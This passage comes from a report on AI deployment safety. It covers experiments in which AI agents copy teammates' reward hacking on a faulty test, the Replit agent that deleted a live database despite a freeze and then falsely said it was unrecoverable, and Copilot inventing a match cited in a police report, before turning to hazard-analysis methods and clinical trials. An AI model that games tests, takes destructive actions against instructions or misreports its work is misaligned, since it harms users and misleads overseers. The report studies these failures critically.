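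*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured copying among AI agents. *Reward hacking* is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

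In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. Most agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

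A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

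Vaid's main explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Rejected cheats also spread, so permission can't be the whole explanation. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. As Vaid acknowledges, the record also showed them a method that worked. An organisation may still spread bad work after catching it if others can see it.

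Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the spread depended heavily on the task. On the second of the two problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

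Warnings worked best early, before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted.

Agents have also copied one another outside this study. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical theorems. The platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. In such cases it is hard to tell how much seeing others' cheats contributed to an agent's own cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes other agents that shared ways to cheat on a message board, which they would probably not have found unless they were already exploring how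 to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

No people took part in Vaid's experiments, so they do not show how errors spread in teams of people and agents. They did not test whether an employee would copy an agent's shortcut, or whether an agent would give a human colleague's shortcut more weight than another agent's. The agents also could not repair the faulty test, which a programmer who heard the warning would probably do. A person might also cheat less for fear of dismissal, or more because of a deadline. Vaid cites earlier research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had, so copying in mixed teams is plausible. However, the percentages above do not show how common it would be.

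### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

How far an error spreads also depends on how much time people have to stop it. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant prompted the sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book calls a system *tightly coupled* if each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack or chance to pause. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see.

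Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Small failures combine in ways that nobody understands until after the consequences arrive. He put nuclear plants in this group. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix problems. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity.

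Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that the theory does not fit even Three Mile Island. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues about it, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the 1979 accident there. On this view, the cause was poor management, which people can improve.

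Hopkins's objection weakens the claim that such accidents are inevitable, but Perrow's two terms are still useful for comparing ways of using a model. An agent that can change live records is tightly coupled to them, while when a model drafts a report for next week's meeting, several people have time to read it first. Both arrangements have failed in practice. The next section covers methods for tracing in advance how errors could spread.

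### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

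Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. In his account on SaaStr, he says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze and the warnings were instructions in a conversation, and the agent could still run commands. Masad later promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk, which suggests Replit had no reliable way to enforce a freeze at the time.

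The agent's command then went straight to the live data, with no person in between, so only Replit's software could have stopped it. Development work and the live product shared one database, which Lemkin writes he had never imagined. He could have asked before putting real records into it, but Replit was in a much better position to know the danger. This is interactive complexity on a small scale, because a link the user didn't know about allowed a development session to threaten live data.

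The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reversed database changes. Lemkin could have checked this, and his posts in LatestLY show that he eventually found that the rollback worked. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like that from the agent. This second error could have done more lasting damage than the first, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

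The model issued a destructive command against instructions and then made a false statement about recovery. It also produced the explanation that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused the command. Replit had given the agent direct access to live data. TechTarget reports that, according to Masad, Replit had not given it access to the proper internal documents. Replit has since changed the arrangement. According to its current guide to development and production, the agent's sessions use a development database, separate from the one behind the published product.

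### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had far more time to catch its error. On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. Such groups bring together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at events. The police had recommended the ban.

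After public criticism, the group met again on October 24 to reconsider the matter, and the police gave it a written report. The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, listed it among eight inaccuracies in the police report in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). One of his interviewees told him that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, records that the chief constable later confirmed this in writing.

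The false match passed through several hands:

| Handover | Who could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot to police research | The person who ran the search, by looking up the match | The match stayed in the research |
| Research to the written report | The force's intelligence unit | Some material bypassed the unit, and its commander had no part in the report |
| Author to the force's leadership | Senior officers | They approved the report |
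| Police to the advisory group | Other members of the group | They did not challenge the police evidence enough |
| Police to Parliament | The chief constable and his advisers | He twice denied that the match came from AI, then corrected himself |

The IOPC (2026), the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, is investigating several people over the case. One is a staff member who is alleged to have found inaccurate information through AI searches and to have done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

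The false match may have helped to keep the ban in place, but it did not cause the original decision, which the group made eight days before it received the report. Other AI material could have had an earlier influence. On October 9 the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and they replied on October 10 with a letter that contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The Home Affairs Committee says that some of this information came from an AI search, but does not identify which parts. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on October 16, though he assumed that the commanders had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

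People introduced errors too. The written report put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, although the figure in the force's own records was about 2,000. The chief constable later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter.

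Copilot invented a match, and the error spread because somebody used the tool without authorisation, nobody checked its answer, and the intelligence unit did not properly review the report before it went out. Cooke concluded that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had affected the police assessment. If everybody who reads a report already expects Maccabi fans to be dangerous, they will tend to make the same errors, so an extra reader adds little protection.

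The force had weeks to find the mistake, so loose coupling alone did not protect it. After MPs asked directly about AI on December 1, the chief constable blamed "social media scraping", and on January 6 he said the match came from a Google search. He corrected this on January 12. By then others in the force had known about Copilot for at least several days, but the committee concluded that nobody had told him before he gave evidence on January 6.

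According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the police inspectorate recommended thorough checks on intelligence prepared with AI in September 2026, and wanted members of safety advisory groups to declare where they had used AI. A declaration would have given every later reader of the West Midlands report a reason to look up the match, which otherwise looked like a fact a police officer had already checked.

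## How can hazards be found before deployment?

Replit separated its agent's working database from live data only after the agent had deleted a customer's records. *Hazard analysis* is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. Three established methods are STPA, which starts from who controls what; FRAM, which starts from how everyday work varies; and FMECA, which starts from a list of things that can go wrong. This section illustrates each method with an analysis, invented for this report, of AI Consult, the tool that comments on clinical officers' notes in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics.

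### STPA: who controls what

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into four steps. The first is to name the losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome that the people involved consider unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard in the clinic is that a patient receives treatment that is dangerous for them. "The model makes a mistake" is not a hazard, because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from a cause tend to overlook the others. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a *constraint*, such as "patients must not receive treatment that is dangerous for them".

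The second step is to draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Penda's managers control the model's instructions and the officers' training. AI Consult can interrupt an officer with a red alert, and the officer controls the patient's treatment. Symptoms and test results come back to the officer, and the officer's notes come back to the model. An officer may reject a red alert, but it still counts as a control action because Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. A similar diagram of Replit's agent would have shown a direct line from a development session to live data.

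In the third step, analysts go through each control action and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. This can happen in four ways:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example for the red alert |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | An officer plans to send home a child with signs of meningitis, and no alert appears |
| Present when it does harm | An alert about a gap in the history interrupts an officer who is treating a patient in severe distress |
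| Too early, too late or out of order | The alert appears after the patient has gone home |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert blocks the record while the officer needs to look up an allergy |

According to Leveson and Thomas, these four categories are provably complete. But there is no limit to the situations within each category, and someone has to think of them.

The handbook also tells analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. This is useful for generative AI, where the usual safeguard is a person who makes the final decision. The analysts would have to keep the missing meningitis alert on the list even if they expected the officer to notice the signs.

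The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain how an unsafe action could happen, or how a safe one could fail to have its intended effect. Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic whose safe dose depends on the patient's kidneys. AI Consult returns a green tick, which is correct for the record as it stands. Ten minutes later, the laboratory enters a result that shows kidney damage. The software sends the record to the model only when the officer finishes typing in a main field, so it requests no new comment and the tick stays on the screen. The officer gives the patient the drug, assuming that the tick takes the new result into account.

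In this scenario the model judged the note correctly, the software followed its rule and the laboratory did its job. The model would score full marks on a benchmark of clinical notes. The danger is that the tick remains after the information it was based on is out of date. The analysts can therefore write a constraint that a comment must not stay on the screen once the record has changed. Engineers could meet it by withdrawing the tick or requesting a new comment.

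Leveson and Thomas describe many real cases in which every part worked as designed. In one, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When Washington state ferries sailed with these cars on board, the devices disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Writing scenarios depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal method, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This suggests that the 2018 handbook gave too little help with this step.

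### FRAM: how everyday work varies

Erik Hollnagel, who also contrasted work-as-imagined with work-as-done, developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). It began as a way to explain accidents that arise when ordinary variations combine, and analysts now use it mainly to study everyday work. *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022) lists four steps: identify the activities in a process, describe how each one varies, analyse how they affect one another, and find ways to monitor and control the variation.

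FRAM calls each activity a *function* and describes it by six aspects. For the function "respond to AI Consult's comment", they might be as follows:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it works on | A comment appears |
| Output | What it produces | A confirmed or changed treatment plan |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The patient is still in the room |
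| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The officer's attention, drugs in stock |
| Control | What guides it | Clinical guidelines, training |
| Time | What limits its timing | The minutes left before the next patient |

The output of one function can become any of the other five aspects of another function. For example, "write the note" produces the text that AI Consult comments on, and "manage the waiting room" determines how much time the officer has. Analysts draw these links and then trace how variation in one function affects the next.

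Suppose the waiting room is full and an officer saves two minutes per patient by writing shorter notes. Half of the short notes lead to an extra red alert about missing history, and each alert takes five minutes to deal with. The alerts add an average of 2.5 minutes per patient, so the officer loses half a minute per patient overall. After 20 patients the officer is ten minutes further behind and has even more reason to keep notes short. If only one short note in five led to an alert, the alerts would add an average of one minute per patient and the officer would catch up.

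The word "resonance" in the method's name refers to this kind of reinforcement. The officer's shortcut is reasonable, and the model correctly identifies gaps in the history. STPA analysts could also find this loop, but they would have to think to include the full waiting room as a circumstance. A FRAM analyst is more likely to hear about it from the officers.

This approach takes a lot of fieldwork. For one study described by Sujan and colleagues, researchers examined how a surgical emergency unit in England looked after patients who might suddenly get worse. They interviewed 31 people and held two workshops with 14 participants. Their suggestions included more chances for staff to talk informally. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that critics might find such advice too generic to carry out.

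They also consider the fourth step of FRAM underspecified, because the original handbook says little more than to monitor and control variability. People have adapted the method so freely that it is "hard to speak of 'the' FRAM".

A review of practice in healthcare supports this. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, examined 68 published studies. All defined a scope and described functions, but only 45 addressed how the functions varied, 30 addressed how variations combined, and 20 covered all of these and the consequences. These counts are generous, because the reviewers credited a study with a step if it mentioned a single aspect of that step.

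Some studies also used "variability" to mean a difference within one activity, while others used it to mean the effect of one activity on another. Only 40 of the 68 studies reported checking their diagrams with the people concerned. Analysts used time less than any other aspect, even though several studies that left it out concluded that it was important. An analyst who left time out of the clinic diagram would miss the loop between short notes and alerts.

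Many of the studies set out only to understand a process, and Luijcks and colleagues accept that the first steps are probably enough for that. But an organisation that wants to know how a new tool could cause harm needs the later steps, which have the fewest worked examples.

### FMECA: a ranked list of failures

In Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA), a traditional engineering method, a team breaks a process into parts, lists the ways each part can fail (the *failure modes*), and ranks them. *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, an analysis of MRI scanning, shows how hospitals usually do the ranking. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for probability, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number between 1 and 1,000.

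For AI Consult, a team might score two failures like this:

| Failure mode | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a vitamin that the patient doesn't need | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Suggests a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The two failures get the same priority, although one could kill somebody. If the team then raises both severity scores by one point, the vitamin's priority rises to 256 and the dangerous drug's only to 216. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) uses the same scores to show why the multiplication is flawed. The scores are only ranks, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. A team can reduce the problem by discussing every severe failure,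 whatever its priority number.

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted FMECA to text written by a model. Eight experts from different fields used earlier research and their own discussions to list 14 failure modes for clinical summaries. They replaced the usual scores for occurrence, severity and detectability with five-point scales. Reviewers then worked independently, in two rounds, to apply the framework to 36 discharge summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

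Agreement between reviewers improved between the rounds, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" on which failure modes were present and "good" on how severe and how detectable they were. "Moderate-to-substantial" usually means a score between about 0.4 and 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two reviewers could still disagree fairly often about whether a summary contained a particular failure. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100.

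This is a useful advance because reviewers can apply the scales to actual text and count how often each failure occurs, instead of guessing how a model might fail. But the 36 summaries covered only four patients, and so very few medical situations. The agreement shows that trained reviewers can apply the scales in similar ways, but it doesn't show that their scores predict harm to patients. Reviewing summaries also leaves out clinic conditions such as waiting rooms and late laboratory results. Penda could use the framework to check the wording of AI Consult's comments, but would need another method to examine when the comments appear and what officers do with them.

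Penda would also have to set its own scores. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, an analysis of a Covid vaccination campaign, warns that scores depend on local conditions such as the available information technology. An error that a Geneva hospital detects easily through its linked records might go unnoticed in a clinic without them.

### Would two teams find the same hazards?

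Shebl and colleagues studied two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009, the teams separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, with a version of the method called FMEA that included the same ranking. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams' scores differed so much that they set different priorities.

The researchers then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the types of incident in 13 cases. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had thought of. The failures that the teams had scored as most probable were not the ones that staff reported most often, but this is weak evidence because there were only 22 incidents and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. The teams' failure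 to list omitted doses is more revealing, because they could have found this type of incident by reading the trust's own records.

STPA has a stricter procedure, but this does not make its results repeatable. In tests of STPA and two similar methods, reliability was only weak to moderate, although STPA identified the most risks. Pooling several people's work seems to help. Dallat and Salmon found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that individual analysts using a related method performed poorly, but that their combined analyses did much better. When experts reviewed the apparent false alarms, they judged some to be credible risks. Disagreement between two teams can therefore be useful if somebody combines their lists instead of choosing one.

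For *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool in which language models draft an STPA, and then applied STPA to tools of this kind. The hazards they found included a report emailed with unresolved errors, a call to the model that leaves no record, and an analysis steered by a tampered system description. They based eight rules for running such a tool on these hazards, and also wrote 21 principles for the content of its analyses, such as not inventing safety standards.

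Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. With two leading models, the analysis covered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight rules. With a weaker pair, it covered 12 principles and three rules. The quality of an STPA therefore depends heavily on who or what carries it out, even when the procedure is the same. The figures should be treated with some caution, because the tool's instructions already contained the principles, and software counted a principle as covered if the text matched certain wording. They also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

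It is hard to measure how much two hazard analyses disagree. In one study, the first method of comparing two analyses reported 100% disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by meaning instead of shared words raised the measured overlap by 43 to 61 percentage points. Human teams also describe the same hazard in different words, so any count of shared items depends on how strict the matching is.

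### Cost and choice of method

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods such as FMECA found, and many more, at a much lower cost. They are leading developers of STPA, and they point readers to presentations at their own university's workshops. The claim that STPA finds more is plausible for accidents in which nothing broke, since a list of broken parts will not include them. The much lower cost is harder to accept as a general rule, because Tetteh and colleagues call STPA "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious" and say that its cost limits its use.

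In their tests with models from five suppliers, the analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A person who spent five minutes on each action would need about 15 hours to review 183 of them, before considering any scenarios. FMECA also takes a lot of work. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (2026) describes the closely related FMEA as resource-intensive and heavily reliant on expert judgement. In Shebl and colleagues' study, the organisers invited 70 hospital staff and 14 took part.

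A model can reduce the work by writing a first draft, but it may leave out what only the staff know. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) had Google's Bard analyse how an English hospital arranges emergency CT scans. Its first draft had eight functions, none of which was moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When they asked about variability, Bard listed plausible errors and departures from guidelines, but largely missed the trade-offs staff make. For example, a radiologist may let new requests wait while finishing a complex report without interruption. Current models are much stronger than Bard and would probably make fewer obvious omissions, but would still need staff to tell them about such habits.

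The methods differ most in what they tend to miss:

| Method | What it would find most easily in the clinic | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | A tick that stays on the screen after a new test result | Informal habits that nobody puts in the diagram |
| FRAM | Short notes and extra alerts that reinforce each other | A rare but severe error that staff have never met |
| FMECA | A wrong dose or an omitted allergy in the model's text | Harm from parts that each work correctly |

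A small organisation could start with the control structure and the table of unsafe actions, which need a few well-informed people and no data. It could then ask staff where the diagram differs from how they work, which would give some of the benefit of FRAM without 31 interviews. FMECA suits the model's output, once experts have real examples of it to read.

### Work that does not exist yet

All three methods have a weakness when the tool is new, because staff can describe how they work today but can only guess how they will work with the tool. Before AI Consult arrived, for example, no officer at Penda had ever answered one of its red alerts. The weakness affects even FRAM, which analysts value for its attention to how work is really done.

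People will also adapt to the tool in ways nobody planned. Officers might learn which phrases prevent a red alert, or put off a decision until they see the tick. They might stop asking colleagues for advice because checking the screen is quicker. Managers might hire less experienced officers because they expect the model to catch mistakes. Each change would alter the system the analysts had studied.

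Developers often do not examine even how the work is currently done. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI, robots and other autonomous technology. Only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. The paper points out that autonomous technology in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside, which testing the technology's accuracy would not reveal.

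Hazard analysis cannot predict how people will behave, but this is not a serious problem for STPA, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a worst-case method that does not estimate what is likely. They illustrate the danger of relying on probability estimates with an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

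They also argue more generally that software and people do not fail at random, so it makes no sense to assign them a probability of failure. This fits conventional software better than a generative model, which does vary at random. Penda can run AI Consult on a thousand old notes and count how often it misses a dangerous plan. But the probability that a patient comes to harm also depends on what officers do when the alert is missing, and there is no record of that before deployment.

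What the analysis can provide is a list of hypotheses and, for each one, something to measure. Leveson and Thomas include test plans and *leading indicators*, which are early signs that risk is increasing, among the uses of their scenarios. For the clinic, the list might begin like this:

| Hypothesis | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Officers write shorter notes when the waiting room is full, which causes more alerts | Length of notes and number of red alerts, by hour |
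| Officers assume that a tick covers results that arrived later | Treatment plans that stay the same after an abnormal result |
| Officers learn wording that avoids red alerts | Red alerts that become rarer while independent reviews find just as many mistakes |

Penda would need to record these figures before switching the tool on, or it could not tell whether notes had become shorter. It could test some of the hypotheses in trials with real users, but others only over months of ordinary work.

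The list covers only hazards that somebody suspected, and the omitted doses in the English hospitals show how easily a whole team can overlook a common problem. To make this less likely, analysts can read past incident reports, combine the lists of several people, and visit a place that already uses the tool to watch the new way of working. For example, when the Welsh ambulance service was considering an AI system that Copenhagen had already piloted, researchers observed and interviewed people to learn about the setting where it would operate. It was the only one of the 22 projects that had studied the wider work system.

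Penda could also repeat the analysis after officers have used the tool for a few weeks. The officers could then describe what they do when a red alert appears, and the analysts could correct the diagram they had drawn from guesses.

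## What do trials with real users find?

A hazard analysis can list how people might respond badly to a tool, but finding out whether they do requires watching them use it. Researchers have done this with AI Consult in Penda Health's clinics, a similar tool in Nigeria, and several chat applications for everyday tasks. The results depended heavily on what they measured.

### Three levels of evaluation

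*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels. *Capability* evaluation examines the model and its technical parts. *Human interaction* evaluation examines what happens when people use the model, including which people it works well for. *Systemic impact* evaluation examines effects on the surrounding organisation, economy or society.

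For AI Consult, a capability test might count how many dangerous prescriptions the model flags in old notes. A human interaction test would check whether officers change a prescription when the model flags it. A systemic test might check whether the clinics start hiring less experienced officers. Researchers can work on all three levels at once.

The same team, at Google DeepMind, collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most examined capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. The team doesn't claim the list is complete, and the list includes only published work, so companies may have tested more in private.

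### A pilot that combined three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to include people in AI evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application handled one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), respecting the user's diet (Meal Planner) and giving accurate travel information (Pathfinder). The tasks stood in for more serious risks. A plot twist, for example, represented confidential information.

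Each application went through three kinds of test. In *model testing*, evaluators sent it a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators read 508 of the conversations and answered questions about them.

The pilot combined all this in a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more risk. In the full report, NIST (2025) gives scores for one application per task:

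| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each did a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains how the index works, adds that the pilot scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. But the tests also gave different results for the same application. TV Spoilers looked riskier with real users than with fixed prompts, while Meal Planner looked much less risky.

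Part of the disagreement arises because the index's field score averages the annotators' score with the users' own ratings, while model testing has no users. In TV Spoilers, users gave the application middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which raised its risk score. It got the best possible score on whether it had revealed spoilers. The users' complaint was apparently that it told them too little, which a test that looked only for spoilers would have missed.

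A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered in both tests. TV Spoilers averages 2.29 in model testing and 2.88 in field testing on those questions, so most of its gap disappears. Meal Planner averages 6.30 and 2.84, so its gap remains. The fixed prompts may explain why. They included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a nut allergy, then for a patient with coeliac disease, and at one point "the more raw, the better". Few ordinary users would ask for all of that, so model testing measured performance on more awkward requests than the field test did.

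The overall score in each example equals the highest of the three test scores. This prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but a single poorly designed test can determine the overall score. The annotators were also unable to decide whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of one set of 741 judgements.

According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA does not certify products, and later versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation so that others can use them. A month earlier, it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more general four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals.

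### Deciding what to measure

An organisation planning its own trial first has to decide what would count as success. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes doing this before choosing a test. In *context specification*, an evaluator asks the people who will buy, use, oversee or be subject to a tool what matters to them, and turns their answers into things that can be observed. The result is a document called a Context Brief.

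The brief gives the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs as controllers. Its managers might ask about productivity, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework. They might also ask whether staff will rely on it too much and lose their own skills. This could happen, the brief explains, if busy recruiters simply take the applications at the top of the ranked list.

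Testers can check on a computer whether the ranking favours one group of applicants, but they have to watch recruiters at work to find out whether recruiters read past the first few names. For instance, they could compare shortlists made by recruiters who hadn't yet seen the ranking with shortlists made by those who had.

Holmes and colleagues only illustrate the method, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions. But it addresses a real problem, since AI Consult comments on everything from malnutrition in children to high blood pressure, and researchers testing it had to choose a single main result.

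### Penda's first study

In the first Penda study, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers who either had or did not have AI Consult. Independent doctors read patient records and looked for mistakes. They found fewer of every type when officers had the tool:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
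| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error every 13.9 visits means avoiding about 7 per 100 visits. Since this was a 13% reduction, the reviewing doctors must have judged that about 55% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, and that about 48% of visits with it still did.

The reviewers could judge only what officers had written down. AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. This is most likely for history-taking, which had the largest reduction in errors. In Penda's routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

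During the study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers learned to avoid mistakes. Officers could also have learned which wording prevents an alert, as the hazard analysis in the previous section suggested. The difference in errors grew after Penda began to encourage use of the tool, which fits the first explanation, but that difference was also measured from the records.

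### The randomised trial in Kenya

A stronger test ran in the same clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026). They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who had just read the tool's advice would remember it when treating the next patient.

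The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of experienced family doctors decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 other patients (2.0%). These unadjusted rates are slightly worse for the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours it. After adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the result is also consistent with the tool having no effect.

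Without adjustment, the odds ratio is 1.08. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the two figures point in opposite directions, but the likely reason is that patients with and without the tool came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the tool looks worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

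| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
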